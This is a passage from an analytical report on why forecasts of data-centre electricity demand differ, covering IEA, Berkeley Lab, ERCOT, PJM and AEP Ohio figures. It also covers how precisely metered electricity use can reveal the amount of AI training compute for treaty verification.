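The last S&P forecast has no published equivalent in terawatt-hours. It would be about 1,140 TWh at S&P's apparent load factor, more than the IEA expects for the whole world, and about 800 TWh at a load factor of 50%. A forecast from the research firm BloombergNEF is also hard to convert. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reports that the firm's base case for the United States is 118 GW in 2030. That would be 1,034 TWh if the figure is average draw, or about 517 TWh if it is capacity and sites use half of it.

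Berkeley Lab's US projection is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's world total. If Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh for the United States and the IEA's 950 TWh for the world are both right, data centres elsewhere would use about 300 TWh in 2030. They used 250 TWh in 2025, so their use would grow by less than 4% a year. The two organisations count equipment in broadly the same way, but Smith and colleagues say that different assumptions about chip shipments led the IEA to a much lower US figure in 2025.

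In September 2026, China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* reported an industry projection of 774 TWh for China alone. Adding Berkeley Lab's reference case for the United States brings the total for the two countries to 1,423 TWh, about 50% more than the IEA projects for the whole world. The Chinese report may count different equipment, but at least one of the three projections is probably far off.

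### Which forecasts have moved

Between 2024 and 2026, EPRI raised its range of scenarios for data centres' share of US electricity in 2030 by about 60%, and 9%, its highest scenario in 2024, became its lowest. EPRI attributes the increase to a surge in projects announced or under construction. S&P raised its forecast for 2030 by 56% in less than a year. The consultancy McKinsey published forecasts of US data centre capacity in March, September and December 2024, each higher than the one before (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*).

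The IEA and Berkeley Lab changed their totals much less, though both base their estimates on equipment and had new data. One reason may be that developers can announce a building within weeks, while chip factories expand slowly. The IEA reports that project lists are growing very fast, but that shortages of memory chips and grid equipment make the most aggressive projections for the next few years less likely. It expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

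The IEA seems to have kept its projection since then. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency was still warning that consumption could double by 2030. Consumption at AI-focused sites is projected to triple between 2025 and 2030, from 155 to about 465 TWh, which would leave consumption at all other data centres growing by about 8% a year.

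### The case for less

Koomey thinks the usual US forecasts are probably too high. In a talk to Ohio manufacturers in August 2026, he pointed out that companies sell AI services for much less than they cost to provide. As prices rise, some customers may use less. He also expects trouble from a lack of good training data, local opposition, slow delivery of power equipment and disappointing profits. Smaller models and specialised chips could reduce the electricity needed for the remaining work, some of which could move to people's phones and laptops. He accepts that AI's electricity use will grow impressively in the near term and that agents are increasing demand.

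His argument is strongest as a list of ways the forecasts could be wrong. It gives less reason to think that electricity use will be lower than forecast, since he also maintains that nobody knows how much electricity AI will use even a few years from now. Demand for paid AI services has also held up so far. The IEA reports that revenue at the major AI companies grew fivefold in a year, although this doesn't prove that the services are profitable.

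Lovins is more worried about wasted money. In May 2025 he warned that utilities and investors could overbuild by hundreds of billions of dollars. He argued that data centres could plausibly account for about a quarter of the growth in US electricity use over the rest of the decade, while many forecasts said half to three-quarters. This can be checked for two years, using Berkeley Lab's model for data centres and Koomey's growth rates for national consumption:

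- 2024: 24 TWh of 84 TWh, or 28%
- 2025: 42 TWh of 98 TWh, or 43%

Lovins's estimate was close for 2024 and too low for 2025. Smith and colleagues' figures put data centres' share of the growth in electricity use from 2024 to 2030 at 33%, nearer to his estimate than to the ones he criticised. But that share assumes that other uses grow by 24% over the period. If they grew by only 1% a year, data centres would account for about two-thirds of the growth, with the same 649 TWh.

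Both critics have outside interests. Koomey lists AMD, Intel and Microsoft among his clients, and Nvidia helped to fund his 2025 report. These ties could bias him in either direction, since chipmakers benefit both from confidence in AI's growth and from reassurance that the grid can cope. Lovins co-founded the Rocky Mountain Institute, which works on clean energy, and has advised companies and governments in more than 70 countries, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a campaign group.

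### The case for more

Mills, whose earlier work the coal industry sponsored, told Congress in 2025 that demand would far exceed the generating capacity now planned. His record is a reason for caution, but other evidence also suggests that demand could be high. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026. The IEA also says consumption could be much higher after 2030, once suppliers have expanded and if people take up energy-intensive uses such as agents and video. 451 Research's forecast for 2025, which many considered bold, was about 10% below its later count.

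Companies that sell forecasts, power equipment or data centres have reasons to welcome high numbers. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy, found an inherent bias in forecasts of data centres' electricity use and traced part of it to how developers do business. EPRI works with Google, Microsoft and Meta, as well as utilities, to make data centres easier for the grid to handle. Chris Taylor runs GridStor, which hopes to sell batteries to data centres, and he would gain if S&P's latest forecast came true. But he told S&P Global that he would bet on a lower number, though he called even the lowest estimates "shockingly large".

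Machines already bought limit how far consumption can fall by 2030. If AI servers last five years, those installed in 2026 will run through 2030. US consumption in 2030 would be no higher than the 302 TWh in Berkeley Lab's model for this year only if companies bought just enough equipment to replace what they retire, or left much more of it idle. Consumption would reach EPRI's low scenario of 380 TWh if growth slowed from 29% this year to about 6% a year, and Berkeley Lab's upper limit of 843 TWh if growth stayed at 29% for four more years.

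## Why do utilities' forecasts differ from the demand that arrives?

Several of the highest projections for 2030 start from lists of planned projects, and much of the information in those lists comes from utilities. US utilities also send the federal energy regulator their own forecasts of peak demand, which the consultancy Grid Strategies added up in its *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025). Expected five-year growth rose from 24 GW in the 2022 forecasts to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. Data centres account for about 90 GW of the 2025 figure, and Grid Strategies thinks that part is probably about 25 GW too high.

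### One project in three queues

Suppose a developer wants to build one 300 MW data centre and has not yet chosen a state. It asks one utility in each of Texas, Ohio and Georgia for 300 MW. Each utility adds the request to its list, the interconnection queue, and may include it in its forecast. The three forecasts could then contain 900 MW for a single site.

Utilities may have no way of knowing about a developer's requests to other utilities. Levy (2025) writes in *Some consumers are paying to power data centers that don’t exist yet*, an Associated Press report, that developers often keep these requests secret for competitive reasons. Texas now makes them disclose requests elsewhere in the state, but that would not reveal requests in Ohio or Georgia. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, runs the electricity market in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Joe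 Bowring, who heads that market's independent monitor, told Levy that "nobody really knows" how much of the forecast demand there is speculative or double-counted.

Many requests never become contracts. After the utility studies what lines and equipment the site would need, the developer may find that the connection costs too much, its financing has fallen through, or another utility can connect it sooner. In this example, the developer signs in Texas and withdraws the other two requests, so the total falls from 900 MW to 300 MW.

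Those 300 MW take years to arrive, and some never do. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, studied the process for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. Developers there reported four to six years for planning and permits, then another one and a half to two and a half for construction. The study also used meter readings from 54 sites. Half of the sites run by large cloud companies began computing within 88 days of first drawing power, but a tenth took almost three years or longer. Peak demand then grew for a year or two as operators filled the buildings with servers, and levelled off at an average of 40–50% of the authorised connection. At that rate, the 300 MW project would peak at 120–150 MW.

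The average daily peak was lower still, at about 20% of the authorised connection for the first 1,000 days and 30% after five and a half years. Berkeley Lab assumes US data centres' average draw is 50% of their interconnection capacity, so the Texas readings suggest this assumption could be too high. The readings are weak evidence about new AI sites, though, because the sample includes 13 cryptocurrency mines and these percentages come from sites that opened before the AI boom.

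The same demand can also appear twice within one forecast. PJM projects ordinary demand from past consumption and economic trends, then adds data centres separately. If it left existing data centres in the historical figures, the model would project their growth and analysts would then add it again. PJM's *2025 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2025) explains that PJM first subtracts these data centres' metered consumption, where utilities supply it. For the 2026 forecast, PJM also rejected the utility Duke's request to add new manufacturing demand, because the economic forecast already covered it.

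### Late and half the size in Texas

ERCOT has compared large customers' requests with what happened. Its executives reported the results to its board in April 2025, in Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel's *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*:

- Large customers due to start between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average.
- Data centres due in those years drew 49.8% of the power they had requested.
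- Projects due in 2024 that had only a letter of support from a utility executive had 55.4% of their load in service by February 2025.

Under rules based on a 2023 state law, ERCOT must accept a utility executive's letter as evidence of future demand when it plans transmission lines, even if the customer has signed nothing. Between the 2024 and 2025 forecasts, the number of projects that relied on such letters for 2030 rose from 92 to 281, and forecast data-centre demand for that year rose from 30 GW to 78 GW. Some of the increase may be due to better reporting, since 17 utilities replied to ERCOT's request for data in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

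ERCOT used the back-test to produce a second, lower forecast. It delayed every new large load by 180 days, multiplied data centres' requests by 49.8%, and multiplied anything that relied on a letter by 55.4%. A 1,000 MW data centre with only a letter therefore counts as:

1,000 MW × 0.498 × 0.554 = 276 MW

For 2031, ERCOT's *Long term Load Forecast RPG* (2025) shows a system-wide peak of 340 GW if every enquiry went ahead, 218 GW in the utilities' forecast and 145 GW after the adjustments.

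These discounts could be too severe. ERCOT measured the letter projects no more than 14 months after they were due, and the average large customer was seven months late, so some of the missing 45% had probably not arrived yet. Some projects may also have drawn half of their request because half of the site had not opened. Multiplying the two percentages would then count the same shortfall twice.

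Rosenberg and colleagues worry more that ERCOT's adjusted forecast is too high. ERCOT based its adjustment percentages on projects due by 2024 but applied them to projects due as late as 2032, which have more time to run into trouble. Most of the large projects with late due dates came with no information that outsiders could use to check whether they were real. The researchers' own forecast matches ERCOT's adjusted one until 2027 and then grows much more slowly. Their argument seems stronger for the early 2030s, because the number of unsigned projects has grown so much since the period ERCOT tested.

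ERCOT's next headline forecast was even higher, despite the back-test. In April 2026, it published a preliminary forecast of 368 GW by 2032, more than four times the state's record demand (Texas Public Radio, 2026). ERCOT used a new process based on utilities' reports about large and medium-sized customers. It said at the time that it believed the forecast was too high and that the figure was "not a prediction of what will be built".

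### What a fee did to Ohio's queue

AEP Ohio, a utility whose demand typically peaks at 10.5 GW, had more than 30 GW of data-centre requests waiting in July 2025. That month, the state's regulator approved a special tariff for new data centres of 25 MW or more. Developers had 45 days to request a formal study and pay a fee, which the law firm Vorys put at $10,000 to $100,000, or they would lose their place in the queue. Those that went on to sign had to accept minimum monthly bills and a charge for leaving early.

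Published accounts of the result give several different totals, which fit together like this:

| Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Requests without a contract before the tariff | More than 30,000 MW |
| Requests for a paid study, at 36 sites | 13,023 MW |
| Contracts signed under the tariff by February 2026 | 5,642 MW |
| Contracts signed before the tariff | 12,219 MW |
| All contracts | 17,861 MW |

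The often-cited drop from 30 GW to 13 GW happened before anyone signed under the new terms. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports a further drop to 5,642 MW, which means that 19% of the original queue ended in a contract. The total of about 17.8 GW comes from *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, an article by RMI, the clean-energy institute that Lovins co-founded. That total is larger than 13 GW because it includes the older contracts, which were never part of the 30 GW.

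The fee was tiny compared with the cost of a data centre, and the sites that stayed in the queue averaged 362 MW. Yet the developers of about 17 GW of proposed demand withdrew their requests or let them lapse rather than pay it. Some may have objected more to the binding terms that came next. Either way, they were not committed to building in AEP Ohio's territory. Nobody has published how many took their plans to another utility, so the 17 GW may still be inflating forecasts elsewhere.

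In September 2025, while the studies were under way, AEP, the utility's parent company, told PJM to expect 11.1 of the 13 GW, growing gradually from 2031 (AEP, 2025). It multiplied the total by 85% because the tariff bills customers for at least that share of their capacity. But a customer that must pay for 85% of its capacity will not necessarily use it, and these customers had not signed anything yet. They eventually signed for about half of AEP's figure. Ohio's manufacturers, who fear paying for unneeded power plants, accused the utility of overstating demand by at least 3.3 GW, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*.

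Georgia Power has an even larger pipeline, at a much earlier stage. RMI reports that in May 2026 the projects in it could draw more than 68 GW by 2032, about four times the utility's record peak. More than 60 GW of that was still in technical review, with no binding commitment. If developers signed for the same share as in Ohio, the 60 GW would shrink to about 11 GW. This is a rough estimate, because Georgia Power's applicants may be more or less serious than AEP Ohio's. Before 2021, Georgia Power connected about 100 MW of large customers a year.

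### PJM's small miss on the low side

PJM published its first report on the accuracy of its data-centre forecasts in May 2026. It compares peak demand in July 2025 with the forecast that PJM had issued that January, six months earlier. The figures in PJM (2026) are:

| Zone | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mainly Virginia) | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW |
| AEP (Ohio and neighbouring states) | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW |
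| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 546 MW | 623 MW |
| Public Service (New Jersey) | 289 MW | 255 MW |
| Other zones | 169 MW | No figures |
| Total | 7,735 MW | 8,167 MW |

The forecast was 5% too low, or 7% counting only the four zones with figures for both forecast and actual demand. Dominion's zone accounts for more than the whole error, because forecasts for the other zones were too high on balance. PJM already had experience with data centres in Dominion's zone, having made special allowance for them since 2014.

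The comparison is imperfect because the forecasts may include more than data centres, as a PJM analyst warns in the presentation *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026). AEP's request to PJM also covered a chip factory, and Dominion's included a reduction for a programme that saves electricity by adjusting voltage. These items are probably too small to turn the result into an overestimate of the kind seen in Texas.

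The two back-tests give such different results because ERCOT checked developers' requests, some of them made years in advance, while PJM checked its own forecast from six months earlier. Most of the 8,167 MW in PJM's test came from buildings that were already running and metered. A small percentage error in total demand can also mean a much larger percentage error in growth. If data centres had drawn 7,000 MW the summer before, PJM would have forecast growth of 735 MW, and actual growth would have been 1,167 MW, or 59% more.

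A miss of 432 MW hardly affects the wider grid. PJM forecast a summer 2025 peak of 154,144 MW for its whole system, and the weather-adjusted peak was 153,870 MW. The actual peak, during a June heatwave, was 160,649 MW, so hot weather mattered far more that year than any error in forecasting data centres' demand.

### How to discount a request

PJM has since become stricter with utilities' requests. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025), a presentation by another PJM analyst, describes the new rules. A project counts as firm only if it has a signed commitment, such as a contract for service or construction. PJM assumes that a firm project will use 70% of its requested capacity, unless the utility has data to support another figure, and will take at least three years to reach that level. PJM generally leaves projects without a commitment out of the forecast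 for years before 2030 and counts them at half afterwards. It then cuts them further to fit national projections.

The same request can therefore produce very different forecasts in different places. For a data centre that asks for 1,000 MW, the rules give these eventual peaks:

| Forecaster | Signed contract | No contract |
|---|---|---|
| PJM, 2026 forecast | 700 MW | None before 2030, then at most 350 MW |
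| ERCOT, 2025 adjusted forecast | 498 MW | 276 MW, with a utility's letter |
| California Energy Commission, main forecast | 469 MW | 221 MW, for an active application |

AEP's method for its Ohio applicants would have given 850 MW without a contract. PJM accepted AEP's total for uncommitted projects because it was less than half of what developers had requested. This is a weak test because the requests may be several times too high.

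The Texas meter readings support a figure for signed projects nearer to 50% than to PJM's 70%. But PJM's figure also has evidence behind it, as one group of electricity cooperatives in Virginia reported, with supporting data, that its data centres use about 73% of the capacity they requested. Virginia's data centres may be fuller than those in Texas, in which case no single percentage will be accurate everywhere.

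### Who pays for a mistake

Developers have good reason to request more power than they need. A place in a utility's queue has usually cost very little, and a developer without one may wait years for power. Applying to several utilities at once also lets a developer choose among prices and connection dates.

Regulators let utilities earn a return on the money they invest in lines and equipment, which gives utilities an incentive to produce forecasts that justify more building. *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (T&D World, 2026) reports that AEP, which serves several states, doubled its contracted new demand to 56 GW in the four months to February 2026, and that its managers signalled its spending plans would also grow significantly. The incentive doesn't prove that the forecasts are wrong. Vincent Sorgi, who runs the Pennsylvania utility owner PPL, told investors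 that data-centre projects "are real" and that there was no near-term risk of building too many power plants. PPL says the projects in its forecast have contracts with financial commitments that often reach tens of millions of dollars.

Grid operators such as PJM and ERCOT don't earn a return on new lines, but they get the blame for blackouts. Texas lawmakers still remember the power failures during the deadly winter storm of 2021. In August 2020, California's grid operator ordered power cuts that affected nearly half a million people after a heatwave pushed demand above what planners had prepared for. Overbuilding is less visible because it raises millions of customers' bills slightly over many years.

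Overbuilding can still be ruinous. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a public power agency in Washington state that began building five nuclear plants because the region's demand had grown by 7% a year for two decades. Growth slowed after the energy shocks of the 1970s, and the agency finished only one plant. In 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds, and some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors.

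If shortages are worse than surpluses, it makes sense to plan for more demand than one expects. Suppose planners think new data centres are equally likely to need any amount between 1,000 and 2,000 MW, and that each missing megawatt does four times as much harm as each unneeded one. They minimise the expected harm by building enough to have an 80% chance of meeting demand (4 ÷ (4 + 1)), which is 1,800 MW, although the average outcome is 1,500 MW. This is a reasonable way to plan, but the 1,800 MW becomes misleading if someone later quotes it as the planners' best guess.

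ERCOT's own budget shows how the choice of forecast depends on the consequences of being wrong. ERCOT funds itself with a fee on electricity, so it would run short of money if it overestimated demand. To forecast this income, it assumes that large customers will arrive 365 days late instead of 180, and it counts only 20% of the energy expected from projects that rely on a letter. When it plans for adequate supply, it counts 55.4% of those projects' peak demand. The gap can't be mainly due to the difference between energy and peak demand, because ERCOT uses the same 49.8% for data centres in both calculations.

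Tariffs like Ohio's are meant to change these incentives by making developers pay for some of their own errors. Bertolacini and colleagues report that 25 utilities in 19 states have approved tariffs for data centres, 18 of them in 2024 and 2025. They point out that under the older rules, other customers mostly covered the cost if a large customer did not turn up. The tariffs should discourage speculative requests, but they do less to change a utility's own reasons for preferring a high forecast.

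### One year, three years and ten years ahead

Machines already running account for most of next year's demand in an established market like Virginia, but for much less of it in a market that is about to multiply in size. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that Texas had 10.2 GW of installed data-centre capacity in 2025, including cryptocurrency mines. For 2026 they give a range of 13.7 to 30.7 GW, depending mainly on when they assume each project will open.

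Delays matter most about three years ahead. For 2027, the study's main case for Texas is 35.8 GW, but the low case, in which projects open a year or two later and some fail, is 19.4 GW. By 2030 the cases are within about 1 GW of each other, because nearly every project on the 2025 list has either opened or failed. That agreement is a little misleading, since the calculation leaves out projects developers had not yet announced.

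The changes in PJM's January 2026 forecast fit this pattern. Compared with the previous year's forecast, the system's summer peak is lower by 2.6 GW for 2026, 4.4 GW for 2028 and 1.6 GW for 2031, but higher from 2033 on (PJM, 2026). PJM now expects the peak to grow by 3.6% a year over ten years, up from 3.1%, and to reach 222 GW in 2036. Weaker expectations for the economy and electric vehicles explain nearly half of the cut for 2026, and stricter vetting of large customers explains most of the rest. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted by Utility Dive, read the changes as delays rather than weaker demand. PJM's rules also push growth into later years, since a project without a contract is not counted in 2029 but can count for half in 2030.

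Ten years ahead, the queue is of little use, because developers have not yet thought of many of the data centres that will exist by then. PJM's successive forecasts of average growth in its summer peak over the next decade show how unstable such a number can be:

- early 2022: 0.4% a year
- January 2024: 1.7% a year
- January 2025: 3.1% a year
- January 2026: 3.6% a year

The first of these rates would add 6 GW in ten years to the 156 GW that PJM forecast for 2026, and the last would add 66 GW. None of the four forecasts has reached its tenth year, so nobody can yet say which was closest.

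Regional forecasters have so little local information that they borrow from national forecasts. PJM estimated that it has about 40% of US data centres and used projections from McKinsey, BCG, BloombergNEF and others to judge growth of up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030 plausible. Rosenberg and colleagues took their national growth rates from studies that included EPRI's, and EPRI builds its scenarios from lists of planned projects. The regional and national forecasts may therefore agree partly because both depend on the same developers' announcements.

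## How precisely does electricity use reveal the amount of AI training?

A regulator who wants to know how much training took place in a data centre does not need a forecast, because the site has already used the electricity and a meter has usually recorded how much. The regulator then has to convert kilowatt-hours into floating-point operations (FLOP). This takes one short multiplication, but an outsider may have to guess most of the numbers in it.

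### From electricity to FLOP

training FLOP = energy × share used for training × peak FLOP per joule × computing utilisation

Energy is the site's metered consumption in joules (1 kWh is 3.6 million joules). The second term excludes electricity used to run finished models or do other work. Peak FLOP per joule is the highest rate at which the site's chips can compute, divided by the power the whole site draws, including cooling. Computing utilisation is the share of that peak rate that the chips achieve in useful work. It is well below 100% even in well-run projects, because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

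Smith and colleagues assume 80% utilisation for training servers, but they define utilisation differently from this formula. They count a server as about 100% utilised whenever it is training, even if its chips reach less than half their peak rate. Using 80% in this formula when the correct value is 40% would double the result.

Take a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is about the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis in September 2024. Berkeley Lab's estimate for demanding training was 7.9 kW for a server with eight H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how the group sizes AI data centres, adds 14% for other computing equipment, and Smith and colleagues' average PUE for AI sites is 1.145. The power per chip is then:

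- 7.9 kW ÷ 8 = 0.99 kW for the chip and its share of the server
- 0.99 kW × 1.14 = 1.13 kW with the other computing equipment
- 1.13 kW × 1.145 = 1.29 kW with cooling and power conversion

So the whole site draws about 130 MW. An H100 can perform up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. If the site does nothing but train for 90 days, at an assumed computing utilisation of 40%, the result is:

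- 130 MW × 2,160 hours = 281 GWh, or 1.01 × 10¹⁵ joules
- 100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ÷ 130 million watts = 7.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule
- 1.01 × 10¹⁵ × 7.6 × 10¹¹ × 0.4 = about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The 130 MW is an average draw. Epoch AI's method would put the site's capacity at about 174 MW, so an inspector who knew only the capacity and assumed it was always fully used would overestimate the site's energy use by about a third.

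A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on these chips needs about 91 GWh, or 0.05% of the 192 TWh that US data centres used in 2024. When Smith and colleagues updated the lab's model, their estimate for 2023 changed by about 8 TWh, enough for nearly 90 such runs, so national statistics cannot reveal a training run. Even a run that drew 2 GW for 90 days, the top of the range projected for 2028, would use 4.3 TWh, less than 1% of what the lab expects US data centres to use that year.

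A site's own meter is much more promising, since a run of this size would account for most of the reading. But it works only for large runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those above 10²². On H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 0.9 GWh, as much as the example site uses in seven hours. A run of 10²² FLOP uses 9 MWh, less than an average American home uses in a year.

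### The same calculation with newer chips

Companies now install newer chips than the H100 in their largest new sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* profiles a newer data centre in Memphis. Citing the owner's stock-market filing, it reports that the first group of machines there has about 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, in servers with a capacity of 210 MW. Epoch AI estimates that together these chips can compute as fast as 278,000 H100s.

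If these servers average 77% of their rated power, as the H100 servers did, and the overheads are the same, the group draws about 212 MW. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, it would use 459 GWh and perform 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore use about 54 GWh, compared with 91 GWh on H100s. The lower figure is less than 0.03% of the electricity that US data centres used in 2024. An inspector who read 459 GWh on the meter and assumed that the site still used H100s would estimate 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 40% too low.

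### Horinger and Colossus 2

The error can be larger when the chips come from another manufacturer. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares Colossus 2 with Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger's working capacity is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power capacity of its computing equipment at 170 MW, which is 18% of the 946 MW at Colossus 2.

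An analyst who knew only Horinger's power and applied Colossus 2's ratio would get:

- 1,112,000 H100-equivalents ÷ 946 MW = 1,175 per MW
- 170 MW × 1,175 = 200,000 H100-equivalents

This is 2.5 times Cottier and Bye's estimate, and well above their 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, because Horinger mainly uses Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. US export controls restrict Huawei's access to advanced chipmaking, and the 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an H100, compared with about 2.5 times for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each 910C still needs about 70% as much power as a Blackwell chip.

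It is also easy to mistake the same site's capacity for the power it uses. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images and estimated that four buildings could support 286 MW of computing equipment. One of the four was not yet running, and Epoch AI assumes that the others have only 76% of their racks filled, the reported rate for the surrounding district. Applying Colossus 2's ratio to the full 286 MW would give 336,000 H100-equivalents, about four times too many.

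The comparison shows how much the type of chip matters, but it doesn't test how well power predicts computing capacity, because Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips at Horinger from the power estimate. They used sales data to judge which chip models Huawei would have installed. No chip count exists outside the company to check their figures against.

Published specifications support the size of the gap. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* reports that a Huawei system with 384 of these chips can perform 300 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, compared with 180 × 10¹⁵ for an Nvidia system with 72 Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that the Huawei system uses four times as much power. Nvidia's system therefore does 2.4 times as much computing with the same power (4 ÷ (300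 ÷ 180)).

American sites also differ from one another. The table uses Epoch AI's profiles of Horinger and Colossus 2, its *Colossus 1*, and its changelog, *AI data centers updates*. The estimates date from June to November 2026, and the power figures cover computing equipment only.

| Site | Main chips | Power capacity | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 1,395 |
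| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia Blackwell | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia Blackwell | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and Blackwell | 340 MW | 276,000 | 812 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| Wuhu | Several Huawei chips and Nvidia H20 | 197 MW | 53,000 | 269 |

Ranking sites by power can give a different order from ranking them by computing capacity. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first, although Colossus 2 had 36% more computing capacity. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 had grown to 1,246 MW and led on both measures, according to Epoch AI.

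Estimates for Wuhu, another Huawei site, show that an analyst can get a site's power right and still misjudge its computing capacity by assuming the wrong chips. On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents but barely changed its power estimate, from 199 to 197 MW. It had replaced most of the Ascend 910Cs in its earlier estimate with other models, including the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export rules.

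Simple conversion rates hide this variation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI treaties, equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Applied to the computing equipment's power, that rate is 15% too low for Colossus 2 and more than double the correct rate for Horinger.

### An error budget

Combining these uncertainties gives a rough total. Each factor in the next table is the square root of the ratio between the highest and lowest plausible values. An estimate at the geometric mean of those two values could be too high or too low by up to that factor.

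| Source of error | Plausible range | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | 269–1,395 H100-equivalents per MW | 2.3 |
| Share of electricity used for training | 20–100% | 2.2 |
| Computing utilisation | 20–50% | 1.6 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 1.4 |
| PUE | 1.09–1.44 | 1.15 |

The range for chips comes from the seven sites above. The low value for PUE is Google's average in 2025, and the high value is an industry survey's average for large data centres. Epoch AI cites both figures.

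The share of AI servers' electricity that goes to training is partly a guess. Smith and colleagues assume that training used about 35% of the power of US AI servers in 2024 and that this will fall to 20% by 2030, but a single site can be entirely different from the average. If a site might have done no training, its electricity use gives only an upper limit on how much it did.

Number format affects the estimate because Nvidia's chips can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use the 8-bit format. An inspector who assumed that an 8-bit run used 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation would count half its operations.

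Evidence on utilisation is scarce. Scher and colleagues assume 50% with 8-bit numbers when they estimate the cost of training. They also estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built on DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The main stage of V3's training used 2,048 chips for just under two months. Even if that stage accounted for all of R1's total, the chips would have averaged only about 40% of their peak rate for 16-bit numbers, or about 20% of their 8-bit peak. The 20% figure is the relevant one because DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit. This suggests that an 8-bit run may achieve a smaller share of a higher peak. If so, the errors from format and utilisation partly cancel out, and the budget is a little too pessimistic.

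If the errors are independent, they will rarely all point in the same direction, so the combined factor is smaller than their product. (The calculation adds the squares of the factors' logarithms and takes the square root.) It gives these totals:

| | Chips unknown | Chips known |
|---|---|---|
| Training used 20–100% of the electricity | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Training used all of it | 2.8 | 1.8 |

With an uncertainty factor of 3.6, a site that used 281 GWh probably did between 3 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training. If an inspector knows that the site has only H100s and was used only for training, the range narrows to between 1.7 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is precise enough to distinguish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP from one of 10²⁶, but not to show whether a developer has exceeded a limit by 30%.

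Knowing which chips a site has helps much less if the inspector doesn't know what the site used them for. More accurate metering would hardly help. Epoch AI's estimates of computing equipment's power, made largely from satellite images, are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Adding an error of that size to the best case in the table raises the total uncertainty only from a factor of 1.8 to about 2.0. With such an estimate, though, the inspector would still need to find out how much of its capacity the site had used, and for how long.

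Treating these factors as independent probably understates the uncertainty, because a company that is good at one kind of efficiency is likely to be good at the others. With the best chips in the table, 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation and a PUE of 1.09, 281 GWh would be enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With the least efficient chips, poor utilisation and most of the electricity going to other work, the total would be about 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty inspector who needs to be sure that a site stayed below a limit has to use the higher figure, which is five times the estimate for H100s.

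*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an alternative called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The 90-day run above takes 216 million chip-hours. Counting chip-hours instead of kilowatt-hours removes the error from PUE, but utilisation and number format remain uncertain, so the factor is still about 1.8 if nothing else is known. However, the register also records what each chip was doing, and inspectors can rerun some of the declared work to check that record.

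### Runs and sites

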